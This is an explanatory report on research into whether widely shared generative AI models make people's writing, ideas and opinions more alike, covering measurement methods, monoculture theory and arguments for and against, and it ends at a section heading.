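# Generative AI and the homogenization of writing, crowdwork and opinion

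## What homogenization means and how it is measured

In research on generative AI, homogenization means that a group's output becomes less varied when many of its members rely on the same few AI systems. In the best-known experiment on it, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, while others could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea to start from. Readers who did not know which writers had this option rated the stories by writers with AI access as more creative on average, but those stories also resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone.

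The drop was in collective diversity, which is how different a group's outputs are from one another, so it cannot be judged from a single story. An editor who needs one story is probably better off if the writer had AI help, but an editor who wants to choose a varied anthology from a hundred such submissions has less to choose from.

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, define homogenization as reduced diversity of meanings across users, which can happen even when individual creativity improves. Other researchers also apply the word to phrasing and style, so two studies of homogenization can measure different things.

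Variety across people is also easy to confuse with variety within one person's work. If ten people each list ten varied ways to improve a stuffed toy, but their lists are nearly the same, the group has about ten ideas instead of a hundred. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, measured the two separately. They found less variety across ChatGPT users but detected no reduction within each user's own list.

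Researchers can also measure the variety of a model's own outputs, without any human writers, by asking a chatbot the same question a hundred times and comparing the answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes repetition within one model from resemblance between models trained by different developers, and treats writing that people produce with AI as a further case. This last distinction matters because people rewrite and reject what a chatbot offers. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), the AI's first drafts were much more alike than the texts participants finally submitted. A repetitive model could therefore cause homogenization among people, but its repetitiveness alone does not establish that it does.

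### The systems and the workers

The AI systems in this report are large language models (LLMs), which underlie chatbots and writing assistants. An LLM produces text one word or word fragment at a time. It computes how likely each possible next one is, and the software then picks one, usually partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers.

Developers first train a model only to predict text, using a very large body of it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may respond to a question with more questions. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Most developers then add preference tuning, in which people or other models rate alternative answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model may end up giving a few likely answers far more often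 than the range of good answers warrants, which researchers call mode collapse.

People who see a suggestion early tend to stay close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and design researchers call it fixation.

Much of the evidence comes from crowdwork, small paid online tasks that people do through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers and companies use these platforms to label data, summarize texts and run surveys and experiments (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). Crowdworkers are the writers in many homogenization experiments. Homogenization is also particularly damaging among them, because a worker who pastes a survey question into a chatbot gives the researcher a model's answer instead of a person's.

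### Comparing words

Three one-line story openings are enough to show how the main measures work.

1. A girl finds a map in the attic.
2. A girl finds a cat in the attic.
3. Upstairs, one child discovers an old chart.

The simplest approach counts shared words. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) uses a standard version, the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Openings 1 and 2 share six words (a, girl, finds, in, the, attic) out of eight, which gives 0.75. Opening 3 shares no words with the other two, so it scores 0 against both.

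Other word-based measures count repeated sequences of several words, or measure how much the texts shrink when a file-compression program compresses them together. The program replaces repeated strings with short references, so a repetitive collection shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) finds that compression captures much the same information as slower counts of repeated phrases. Researchers can apply the same methods to grammar by replacing each word with its part of speech and looking for recurring patterns.

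These measures are easy to compute, and anyone can check them by hand. They capture surface diversity, or variety in words and phrasing. In the example, they rank the pairs badly if we want to compare the stories, because openings 1 and 3 tell the same story. Conceptual diversity, or variety in ideas regardless of wording, needs a different measure.

### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network produces to represent the meaning of a text. Developers can train the network to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Each list defines an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. When both arrows have length 1, calculating it only requires multiplying each number in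 one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adding up the results.

To get one number for a whole group, researchers average over every pair. For *n* texts with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, the average pairwise similarity is

**H = [2 ÷ (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)**, where the sum runs over all pairs with i < j.

The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs, which is 3 for three texts and 4,950 for a hundred. Real embeddings are too long to print, so this example uses invented ones of two numbers each: (1, 0) for opening 1 (the girl and the map), (0.6, 0.8) for opening 2 (the girl and the cat), and (0.96, −0.28) for opening 3 (the child and the chart). The cosine for openings 2 and 3 is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × (−0.28) = 0.352.

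| Pair | Word overlap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The most similar pair differs between the two columns, and the embedding column gives the correct pair if similarity is judged by story. The 0.64 average at the bottom can show homogenization only by its difference from the average for comparable people who wrote without AI.

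Studies calculate similarity in different ways. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group, while Jo and Raghavan scored each participant by average similarity to everyone else. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) gives a shortcut for calculating the average similarity between pairs. It equals the squared length of the sum of the arrows, minus *n*, all divided by n(n − 1). In the example, the sum is (2.56, 0.52) and its squared length is 6.82, so the result is 3.82 ÷ 6, or 0.64 again. For a large group, this is almost exactly the squared length of the average arrow. This reveals a weakness of the measure, because anything all the texts have in common raises the score, including their language, the topic the experimenter set, or a quirk of the embedding model.

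### Counting ideas and style

A more direct method is to sort the texts by idea and count the ideas. The three openings contain two, a found map and a found cat. But a plain count can overstate variety when one idea dominates. If 91 of 100 texts share one idea and the other nine are each unique, the count is ten. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) accounts for each idea's share of the texts, *p*, by using an "effective number", exp(−Σ p ln p). This gives about 1.6 for those 100 texts, compared with 10 for a collection of ten equally common ideas.

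In the study by Anderson and colleagues, human coders sorted 1,271 ideas into 181 categories without seeing which tool each participant had used. Human coding comes closest to what most people mean by "a different idea," but it is slow, and the result depends on how broad the coders make their categories. Counts of unique ideas, those that no other participant gave, also depend on the number of participants, because in a larger group someone else is more likely to have given the same idea. Asking people to rate how diverse a set of texts looks is riskier, because judges may confuse diversity with quality, as they did in earlier work that *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cites. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, assign the labels. This is fast and does not rely on embeddings, but the results depend on one model's judgment of what counts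 as the same.

To measure homogenization of style, researchers often pick a feature they can count and see how much it varies between writers. Suppose four people write sentences averaging 8, 12, 20 and 28 words, and with a chatbot's help their averages become 15, 16, 18 and 19. The group mean is 17 both times, but sentence length has homogenized, because the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) has dropped from 59 to 2.5. If all four had instead added five words to their averages, the style would have shifted but the variance would have stayed at 59. Features like this are easy to interpret, but each covers only one habit and none measures ideas. A researcher who tests fifty of them will also find some that narrow and some that do not.

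### Where the measures mislead

Text length is the most serious problem, because AI help often changes it and length alone can change similarity scores. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so that the authors and comments were the same at every length. Average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 with DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, which was trained for that task. It stayed nearly flat with a third model, mpnet.

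Text length also affects word-based measures, but the direction depends on the measure. The ratio of different words to total words falls as a text grows, because words like "the" and "of" repeat, so longer texts look less varied. Entropy, which increases as a text spreads over more words, can make longer texts look more varied. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), entropy rose closely with word count (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match). The study's measure of variety in meaning tracked word count even more closely, at 0.94, so the analysis removed the part of each score that length predicted.

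The danger is greatest in natural experiments, which use an outside event, such as ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in place of random assignment. Many things besides AI use can change how much people write from year to year. Liu and Shu propose an easy check, which is to replace every text with a random one of about the same length and rerun the analysis. Any trend that remains comes from length. Liu had earlier reported that conservative Reddit users appeared to grow more alike after late 2022 relative to liberal ones, and random comments reproduced 81 percent of that result. Researchers can also compare texts only with others of similar length.

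The choice of embedding model matters nearly as much. Two randomly chosen Reddit comments had an average similarity of 0.92 under DeBERTa, 0.52 under BGE and 0.11 under mpnet. A score of 0.6 would be extremely low under DeBERTa but high under mpnet, so raw scores from studies that used different models aren't comparable. The usual correction is to subtract the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescale the result to length 1. When Liu and Shu applied this to the Doshi and Hauser stories, the finding reversed, and AI-assisted stories appeared more diverse. Those stories were close to the overall average, so little remained after the subtraction, and rescaling the small remainders amplified noise that hid how similar the stories were. Without the correction, the original finding held under all three models.

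Answers can also score as highly similar simply because they respond to the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues, in the 2025 paper that introduced the phrase "Artificial Hivemind," treated similarity above 0.8 as a sign that language models converge, and compared it with answers to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them passed 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in general passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the 0.11 baseline implies. Neither team had a sound human sample, so it is unknown how similar people's answers to those prompts would be.

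Varied wording can hide a repeated idea, as it did in the third story opening. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes plot elements that recur across generated stories in different words and in a different order, which word-variety scores cannot detect. Similarly, in Jo and Raghavan's story task, participants who revised AI drafts ended up with wording about as varied as that of people writing alone, but most embedding measures still showed their stories as more alike. Embeddings and idea counts can also disagree. Anderson and colleagues found narrowing with embeddings but no detectable difference in the number of unique ideas. There is no standard measure to settle such cases, so Jo and Raghavan named eleven in advance, seven based on embeddings and four on words, and looked at the overall pattern. This is a reasonable way to avoid choosing a measure just because it shows an effect.

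### How large is a difference?

Because the scales differ so much, studies often report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Anderson and colleagues' participants listed an average of 8.39 ideas with ChatGPT and 7.32 with a deck of creativity cards. The typical spread was about 3.3 ideas, so *d* is 1.07 ÷ 3.3, or 0.32. The gap on their embedding measure was only 0.04, but the reported *d* was 0.47 because scores on that measure varied little from person to person. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 69 percent of the other group.

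Even *d* depends on what the researcher counts as one observation. Liu and Shu reanalyzed the Doshi and Hauser stories, measuring effects in units of the spread among unaided writers. When they scored each story against the rest of its group, the effect of one AI idea was 0.29 to 0.50, depending on the embedding model. When they used average pairwise similarity instead, the effect was 0.58 to 1.03.

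## The case that shared AI models narrow what people produce

Computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California make the broadest version of this argument. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that LLMs are making people more alike in how they write, what they believe and how they reason.

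The argument begins with how LLMs are trained. Some groups wrote far more of the training text than others. Training strengthens the common patterns in that text and smooths over the rare ones, and preference tuning narrows the range further. The models' output therefore leans toward the norms of English-speaking, wealthy and highly educated people, and readers may mistake those norms for a neutral standard of good writing.

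Scale adds to the narrowing, because hundreds of millions of people get text from the same few models. They often accept a suggestion that seems "good enough" instead of writing their own, so the models' patterns enter human writing, and later models learn from that writing. People who never use a chatbot may pick up these patterns too. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a university news release, Sourati says that someone surrounded by people who think and speak in a certain way would feel pressure to match them, because that way would seem more credible.

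The last step in the argument is that if everyone's reasoning passes through the same models, a group may have more skilled members but lose the differences that let one member catch what another missed. Sourati and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, who held that people can approach full knowledge of a subject only by hearing every variety of opinion on it. They also cite a 2004 result by Hong and Page, in which groups of problem solvers who worked in different ways beat groups of the most capable individuals.

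The paper concedes that variety has drawbacks. People need some common ground to coordinate, and a standard language can reduce prejudice against speakers of nonstandard dialects. An obvious objection is that schools, books and search engines made people more uniform long before chatbots. The paper responds that students still have to absorb a textbook's method and adapt it as they apply it, whereas an LLM supplies the reasoning already worked out and written up. This is plausible, but it is a claim about degree, and the paper doesn't estimate how much uniformity the older technologies caused.

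### Why a better tool can leave everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field if they are all planted with the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that, even without such a disaster, a group may not benefit from sharing an algorithm that is better than what its members would manage alone.

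In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. A human evaluator spots the outstanding candidate 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm 80 percent. A ranking that misses this candidate places them too low for a firm using it to hire them. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

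| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own evaluator** | 42% | 36% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 56% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice whether the other firm uses human evaluators (56 percent against 42) or the algorithm (40 percent against 36). Both firms therefore adopt it, and each has a 40 percent chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, down from 42 percent if both had used human evaluators. They do worse because two independent evaluators both miss the candidate only 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), while the shared algorithm makes both firms miss 20 percent of the time.

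Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap, provided that two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must be better off when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking always meet these conditions, others meet them only sometimes, and in one of them sharing a ranking makes no difference.

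The losses they calculate are small. In one two-firm case the total value of the hires falls by about 4 percent, and in a three-firm case the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They left open how large the loss could get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) found in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, under fairly general conditions, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what self-interested firms achieve. They find this reassuring, although the bound still allows a loss of half. The theory shows that sharing a better tool can backfire, but it gives little reason to expect a large loss in a typical case.

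### When the same people lose everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan examined the loss to employers, while *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looks at applicants. Its component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same parts, such as training data or an underlying model, tend to fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues test this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. For example, if three employers each rejected 20 percent of applicants independently, all three would reject the same 0.8 percent. If the real figure is 4 percent, the ratio is 5.

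In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing an underlying model, which is closer to what happens when many people use one chatbot, had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted the model to each task.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real hiring too. It analyzed about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended against 4 percent for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier study of 83,000 applications to large US firms, the pattern of rejections closely matched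 what independent decisions would produce.

### From hiring to writing

It isn't obvious that monoculture theory applies to chatbots. Firms that buy the same ranking get the same list, but writers who use the same chatbot type different requests, get different answers and can edit them. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, applies the theory by making a testable assumption that, when people want the same thing, rewording the request changes the answers less than switching to another tool does. This is plausible partly because developers try to make a model respond consistently to requests that mean the same thing, and Raghavan's experiments also supported it.

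The harm is also different, because only one firm can hire the outstanding candidate, but any number of writers can use the same plot. A second story about a found map doesn't hurt the first writer unless the two compete for readers, in which case they have a reason to differ. In one of Raghavan's examples, two producers each choose between a type of content worth 3 and a type worth 2, and they split the value if they choose the same type. If both always made the first type, the total value would be 3. When each acts in their own interest, they make it 80 percent of the time, which raises the average total to 3.6. The average total is highest, at 3.8, when each makes it 60 percent of the time.

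Competition recovers most of the lost value in this example, but Raghavan proves that it never produces more variety than would be best, and may produce less. Competition also weakens the pessimistic view only where people gain from being different, and people writing office reports or answering surveys usually don't.

### Private gain, shared loss

In Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, much as in the hiring example, each writer had a reason to use the AI ideas, and the collection became less varied. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls their result a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, describes creative diversity as a public good, since "each person's distinctive contribution enriches the pool from which others can draw." A writer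 who uses AI keeps the whole benefit of a better story and bears only a small part of the loss in variety. The writer may not notice that loss, because, as Mikeda points out, users can easily judge whether a draft is well made but have no way to check with current chatbots whether other people would get nearly the same one.

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, put the cost to each user into a formula:

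**cost = γ × (1 − e^(−XΔ))**

Here γ is the value of standing out, X is the number of other people using the same model, and Δ is how much more the model's outputs overlap with one another than unaided people's do. Suppose that γ is 10, Δ is 0.02 and using the AI brings a benefit of 3 before subtracting the loss from overlap. With nine users, each loses about 1.5, so together they gain about 14. But a tenth person would also gain by joining, and adoption continues until there are 18 users, because each newcomer ignores the loss they impose on everyone else. By then each user loses 2.9, and their combined gain has shrunk to about 2. Azad and Baten chose this form of the equation partly for simplicity, so it illustrates the dilemma without showing how severe it is in practice.

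Variety does not have to fall steadily as more people adopt AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give the average difference between two texts when a share *x* of the group uses AI:

**(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B**

The first people in a group to use AI can add variety because their texts differ from everyone else's. If two unaided texts differ by 0.6 on average, two AI-assisted texts by 0.3, and one of each by 0.7, the average difference across the whole group starts at 0.60, rises to 0.62 when a quarter of the group uses AI, and then drops to 0.58 at half and 0.30 when everyone does. The narrowing could therefore go undetected in a study of a population that has only partly adopted AI. In the stories and scientific hypotheses that Nguyen and colleagues collected, variety generally fell as adoption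 rose, while average quality improved.

### How better guesses can make a worse crowd

Where a question has a right answer, it is possible to calculate exactly what a group loses. Take the average of everyone's guesses as the crowd's guess, and measure each error as the squared distance from the truth. Then:

**crowd error = average squared error − variance**

Suppose three people guess a quantity whose true value is 100, first on their own and then after consulting a model that suggests about 120.

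| | Guesses | Average squared error | Variance | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | 80, 110, 140 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| **With the model** | 118, 120, 122 | 403 | 3 | 400 |

The individual guesses improve on average with the model, but the crowd's error quadruples because all three guesses are too high. Without the model, the low guess offset much of the error in the high ones.

*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that this identity guarantees only that the crowd's squared error is never greater than the average member's. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that more variety does not by itself reduce the crowd's error, because wilder guesses also raise the average error. The crowd gets worse only if variance falls by more than average error does, as in the example, where variance falls by 597 and average error by 297. A shared source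 makes the crowd less accurate only if it also leads people to share a mistake. If the model had suggested 100, variance would still have collapsed, but the crowd would have been right.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this narrowing on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Models from three vendors made strongly correlated errors, so forecasters who relied on them could have made the same mistakes. But after ChatGPT's release, Spiro detected no drop in the variance of the site's forecasts and no pull toward the models' answers beyond ordinary movement toward the truth. This is weak evidence against the claim that shared models narrow what people produce, because the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting a pull of the size it estimated. The site's combined forecasts were also much more accurate than the models', so users had little reason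 to copy the models.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, is a clearer counterexample, although it used a predictive AI system instead of a chatbot. With AI help during the task, individual accuracy rose from 67.8 to 75.5 percent and majority-vote accuracy from 70.5 to 82.6 percent. People's remaining mistakes also became more varied.

### What the view predicts

If shared models cause the narrowing, it should appear across many tasks, including stories, essays, survey answers and forecasts, and it should affect ideas, opinions and reasoning as well as style. If AI only made people's sentences more similar in length, that would support only a small part of what Sourati and colleagues claim.

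If models reproduce the norms of wealthy English-speaking societies, writers in India or Nigeria who use AI should move toward those norms, and differences between countries should shrink. These effects could grow over time. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI text degrades later models, and *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that less variety among people would slow the buildup of cultural improvements over generations.

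The most doubtful prediction is that spreading users across several companies' chatbots would help little, which Sourati and colleagues imply when they write of "increasingly similar models". *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers some support, finding that models from different companies often pick the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. But Raghavan found that different tools give substantially different answers in a word game that rewards unusual ones. Both findings can be true, because models may make the same factual mistakes and still suggest different stories. The more the models differ on open-ended tasks, the more narrowing a group could avoid by using several of them.

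## The case that the narrowing is limited and depends on use

Few researchers who make this case reject the experimental results. They doubt that a half-hour online task predicts what people write when something is at stake, that variety missing from one place has disappeared altogether, or that all of it was worth keeping. Their arguments are not all consistent. One implies little narrowing wherever people compete, while another implies a marked narrowing first and a benefit later.

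### Reasons to stand out

Participants in a typical experiment earn a few dollars for writing something that nobody they know will read. Jo and Raghavan argue that such participants may accept the first AI suggestion to finish quickly. Applicants to a selective college have more reason to sound distinctive, because an essay that sounds like everyone else's could get them rejected.

They also complain that most experiments allow only one kind of AI use, either asking for ideas or accepting suggested text while typing. Outside the laboratory, people ask for a draft, reject parts of it, request changes and rewrite the rest. Each round of revision adds more of the writer's own preferences, so experiments without revision may overstate the narrowing.

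Raghavan extends the argument from writers to AI developers. In the word game that rewards unusual answers, the best model depended on how many players competed. The results suggested that weaker models would still keep some users, because their answers were less common. Competition could therefore make both the writing and the models more varied.

The argument assumes that writers lose something by resembling other people, and that they know it. Even then, the narrowing may be only partly corrected. In Jo and Raghavan's own trials, rewarding originality made AI users' writing more varied, but still less varied than that of people working alone. A clear narrowing in high-stakes writing, where people have strong reasons to differ, would refute the argument.

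High stakes did not keep many applicants to one US master's program from handing much of their essay writing to a chatbot. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to the program, a competitive one in public policy that banned AI-written essays from 2023. In 2025, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one essay that a commercial detector classified, with high confidence, as mainly AI-written. The detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT.

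Heavy use of AI doesn't prove that admissions essays became more alike. Jo and Raghavan acknowledge evidence that the essays have converged in surface features, but consider it an open question whether the underlying stories and styles have too. *Impersonal Statements*, which draws on more than 160,000 US admissions essays, reports "deep homogenization" even though the vocabulary became more varied. This kind of result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the narrowing is limited.

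### The wish to be distinct

People may also want to differ when nobody rewards them for it. *AI与人* ("AI and People"; Liu Xia, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* about a feature in *Nature*, cites Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento. He points out that globalization has reduced some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, while new small-scale cultures keep emerging. Liu Xia attributes this resilience to a desire for distinctiveness, which grows when people fear that readers will mistake their words for a machine's. Some now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

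Readers give writers good reason to avoid sounding like AI. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, about half of them probably AI-written. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed came from AI, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and for whether AI had actually written them.

But the officers often guessed wrong. Given one AI-written essay and one human essay, they would rank the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. People can only react against sameness they notice. Writers can easily spot and drop a telltale word, but if they never see the other applicants' essays, they can't tell that hundreds open with the same childhood memory.

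The argument therefore depends on people being able to detect the sameness that matters, and on their changing more than their vocabulary to avoid it. It would fail if people stopped using AI-sounding phrases but their ideas stayed just as similar. A new subculture also does not bring back a lost language, so the history of languages is less reassuring than it looks.

### Variety that moves elsewhere

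De Rooij and Biskjaer found a small average narrowing in their pooled analysis. They interpret it as a gradual "reorganization of creative diversity" that depends on the scale at which one looks, rather than as a loss of creativity.

In an invented example, ten people each list ten uses for an empty shop. Without AI, each person stays with what they know, so the nurse lists ten health services, the cook lists ten kinds of restaurant, and the group covers ten themes. With a chatbot, every list has one idea from each of the same ten themes. Each list is more varied and the lists are much more alike, but the group still covers ten themes. If the chatbot had instead given everyone the same four themes, each list would still be more varied than without AI, but the group would have lost six themes.

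Calling the change a reorganization therefore assumes that variety lost between people reappears elsewhere, such as within each person's work. A fall in the group's total range, with no gain at any other level, would refute this reading. Anderson and colleagues detected no loss of variety within each user's list, but this does not make up for the loss between users. De Rooij and Biskjaer's reading still accepts that narrowing happens, and they also found signs that it may outlast AI use and extend to real-world settings.

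Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, goes further and argues that sameness within fields can produce new combinations between them. The mechanism has several steps:

1. AI rewrites specialized work in a common, standardized form.
2. Ideas then move more easily between fields, because outsiders can understand them.
3. AI also takes over much of the filtering and summarizing, which leaves people more attention for comparing ideas.
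4. People pick out the combinations worth pursuing.

In one of Ghafouri's hypothetical examples, a team working on Alzheimer's disease notices that an AI-generated compound shares a chemical feature with one designed for cancer. The team can see the connection because both fields now describe molecules in the same way. Over time, novelty would follow a U-shaped curve, first falling along with variety and later rising again because of new combinations.

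The recovery in novelty depends on people selecting and recombining AI output instead of just accepting it, and Ghafouri predicts that novelty will keep falling where they don't. Too much convergence would also destroy the material they need to recombine. The claim is therefore narrower than "homogenization helps innovation."

Ghafouri supports the idea with historical cases, including the printing press, which gave scholars a shared foundation for the Scientific Revolution. The comparison is imperfect because printing did not give every author the same first draft. It gave readers identical copies of books, which made the books easier to compare with one another.

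Ghafouri writes that the framework would be refuted if, after widespread adoption, novelty either declined steadily and never recovered or rose immediately without an initial dip. An immediate rise would be fairly easy to recognize, but a permanent decline would be harder to confirm because the framework sets no limit on the delay before recovery. However long the decline lasted, a defender could say that the recovery had not started yet.

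### Tasks that call for the same answer

Users don't need varied answers to a factual question, such as what the boiling point of water is. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types according to which differences between answers would matter to a user.

| Type of task | Example | Difference that matters |
|---|---|---|
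| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | A different outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | A different method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | A different strategy |
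| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | A different factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Different creative elements, such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | A different view |

The number 196 has nine divisors whichever method one uses, so varied answers there would mean errors. Varied methods could still help a student.

A single similarity score can count a change of wording as valuable variety when the user would see none. Jain and colleagues asked people whether pairs of GPT-4o answers differed in a meaningful way. Across all the tasks tested, embedding scores correlated fairly well with those judgments (about 0.8). For questions with one correct answer, the correlation was only 0.43, though this was based on just 15 pairs.

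Many requests call for both sameness and variety. Dhingra gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The answer should give everyone the same facts about drug interactions and dangerous doses, but it should also offer a broad range of treatments.

The argument is reassuring only if AI mostly narrows things that ought to be uniform. Equal or greater narrowing in stories, advice and opinions would weaken it, and most of the experiments test stories and ideas.

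### Help for weaker and second-language writers

Some of the variety in unaided writing comes from mistakes. If five applicants' essays contain many grammatical errors and five contain none, a tool that corrects the errors makes the ten essays more alike, and few readers would regret the loss of that variety.

Isley and colleagues found that essay quality rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially among international applicants. An LLM scored the essays, using weights that the researchers had fitted to admissions officers' ratings. Most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity, with a smaller improvement in substance, such as how well an essay answered the question. In 2025, 69 percent of international applicants submitted at least one essay flagged as AI-written, compared with 39 percent of domestic applicants.

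Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* that LLMs may offer good feedback to students who have little other writing support, but may also standardize students' voices. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) examines the same tension with a mathematical model of authors who repeatedly interact with an LLM. Help from a shared LLM can make each author easier to understand while reducing linguistic diversity across the population. Under some conditions, an LLM personalized to each author can preserve that diversity.

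The case for this benefit depends on AI correcting a writer's language without replacing what the writer wanted to say. It would be much weaker if second-language writers' examples, opinions and cultural references moved toward a common norm along with their grammar.

Better prose may not help the writer. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after Isley and colleagues adjusted for many applicant characteristics. For the average AI user, who submitted 2.32 such essays, that comes to about 3.5 percentage points. Differences that the application files don't record could explain the gap, and readers may have been reacting to applicants breaking a rule as much as to the writing. Still, the applicants with the most to gain from better English were also the most exposed to this penalty.

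### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that people who use the same chatbot often produce more similar work in experiments. They differ on five questions.

- How large is the effect? A small average difference suggests a modest problem to de Rooij and Biskjaer. Sourati and colleagues worry about what even modest pressure does when hundreds of millions of people feel it every day. Experiments can measure the effect of one session, but not how many such effects add up.
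- Does AI narrow ideas or mainly style? Shared grammar and sentence patterns matter much less than shared arguments, plots and opinions. Evidence that people's wording varies again after editing would reassure only those who care mostly about wording.
- Does the narrowing occur outside experiments? Jo and Raghavan expect competition and repeated revision to reduce it. A decline in variety among people with strong reasons to differ would count heavily against them, provided that researchers could separate AI's effect from other changes over the same years.
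- Does it come from the models or from the way people use them? If models offer everyone nearly the same material, better habits can recover only part of the variety. If the main cause is that people accept the first answer, then different incentives or tools could recover much more without any change to the models.
- Does it last? Sourati and colleagues expect a feedback loop between people and models to strengthen it. Acerbi's historical view points to new sources of variety, and Ghafouri predicts an eventual recovery if people curate actively. A narrowing that ended when people closed the chatbot would be a much smaller concern than one that remained in their unaided writing.

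## Stories, essays and ideas in controlled experiments

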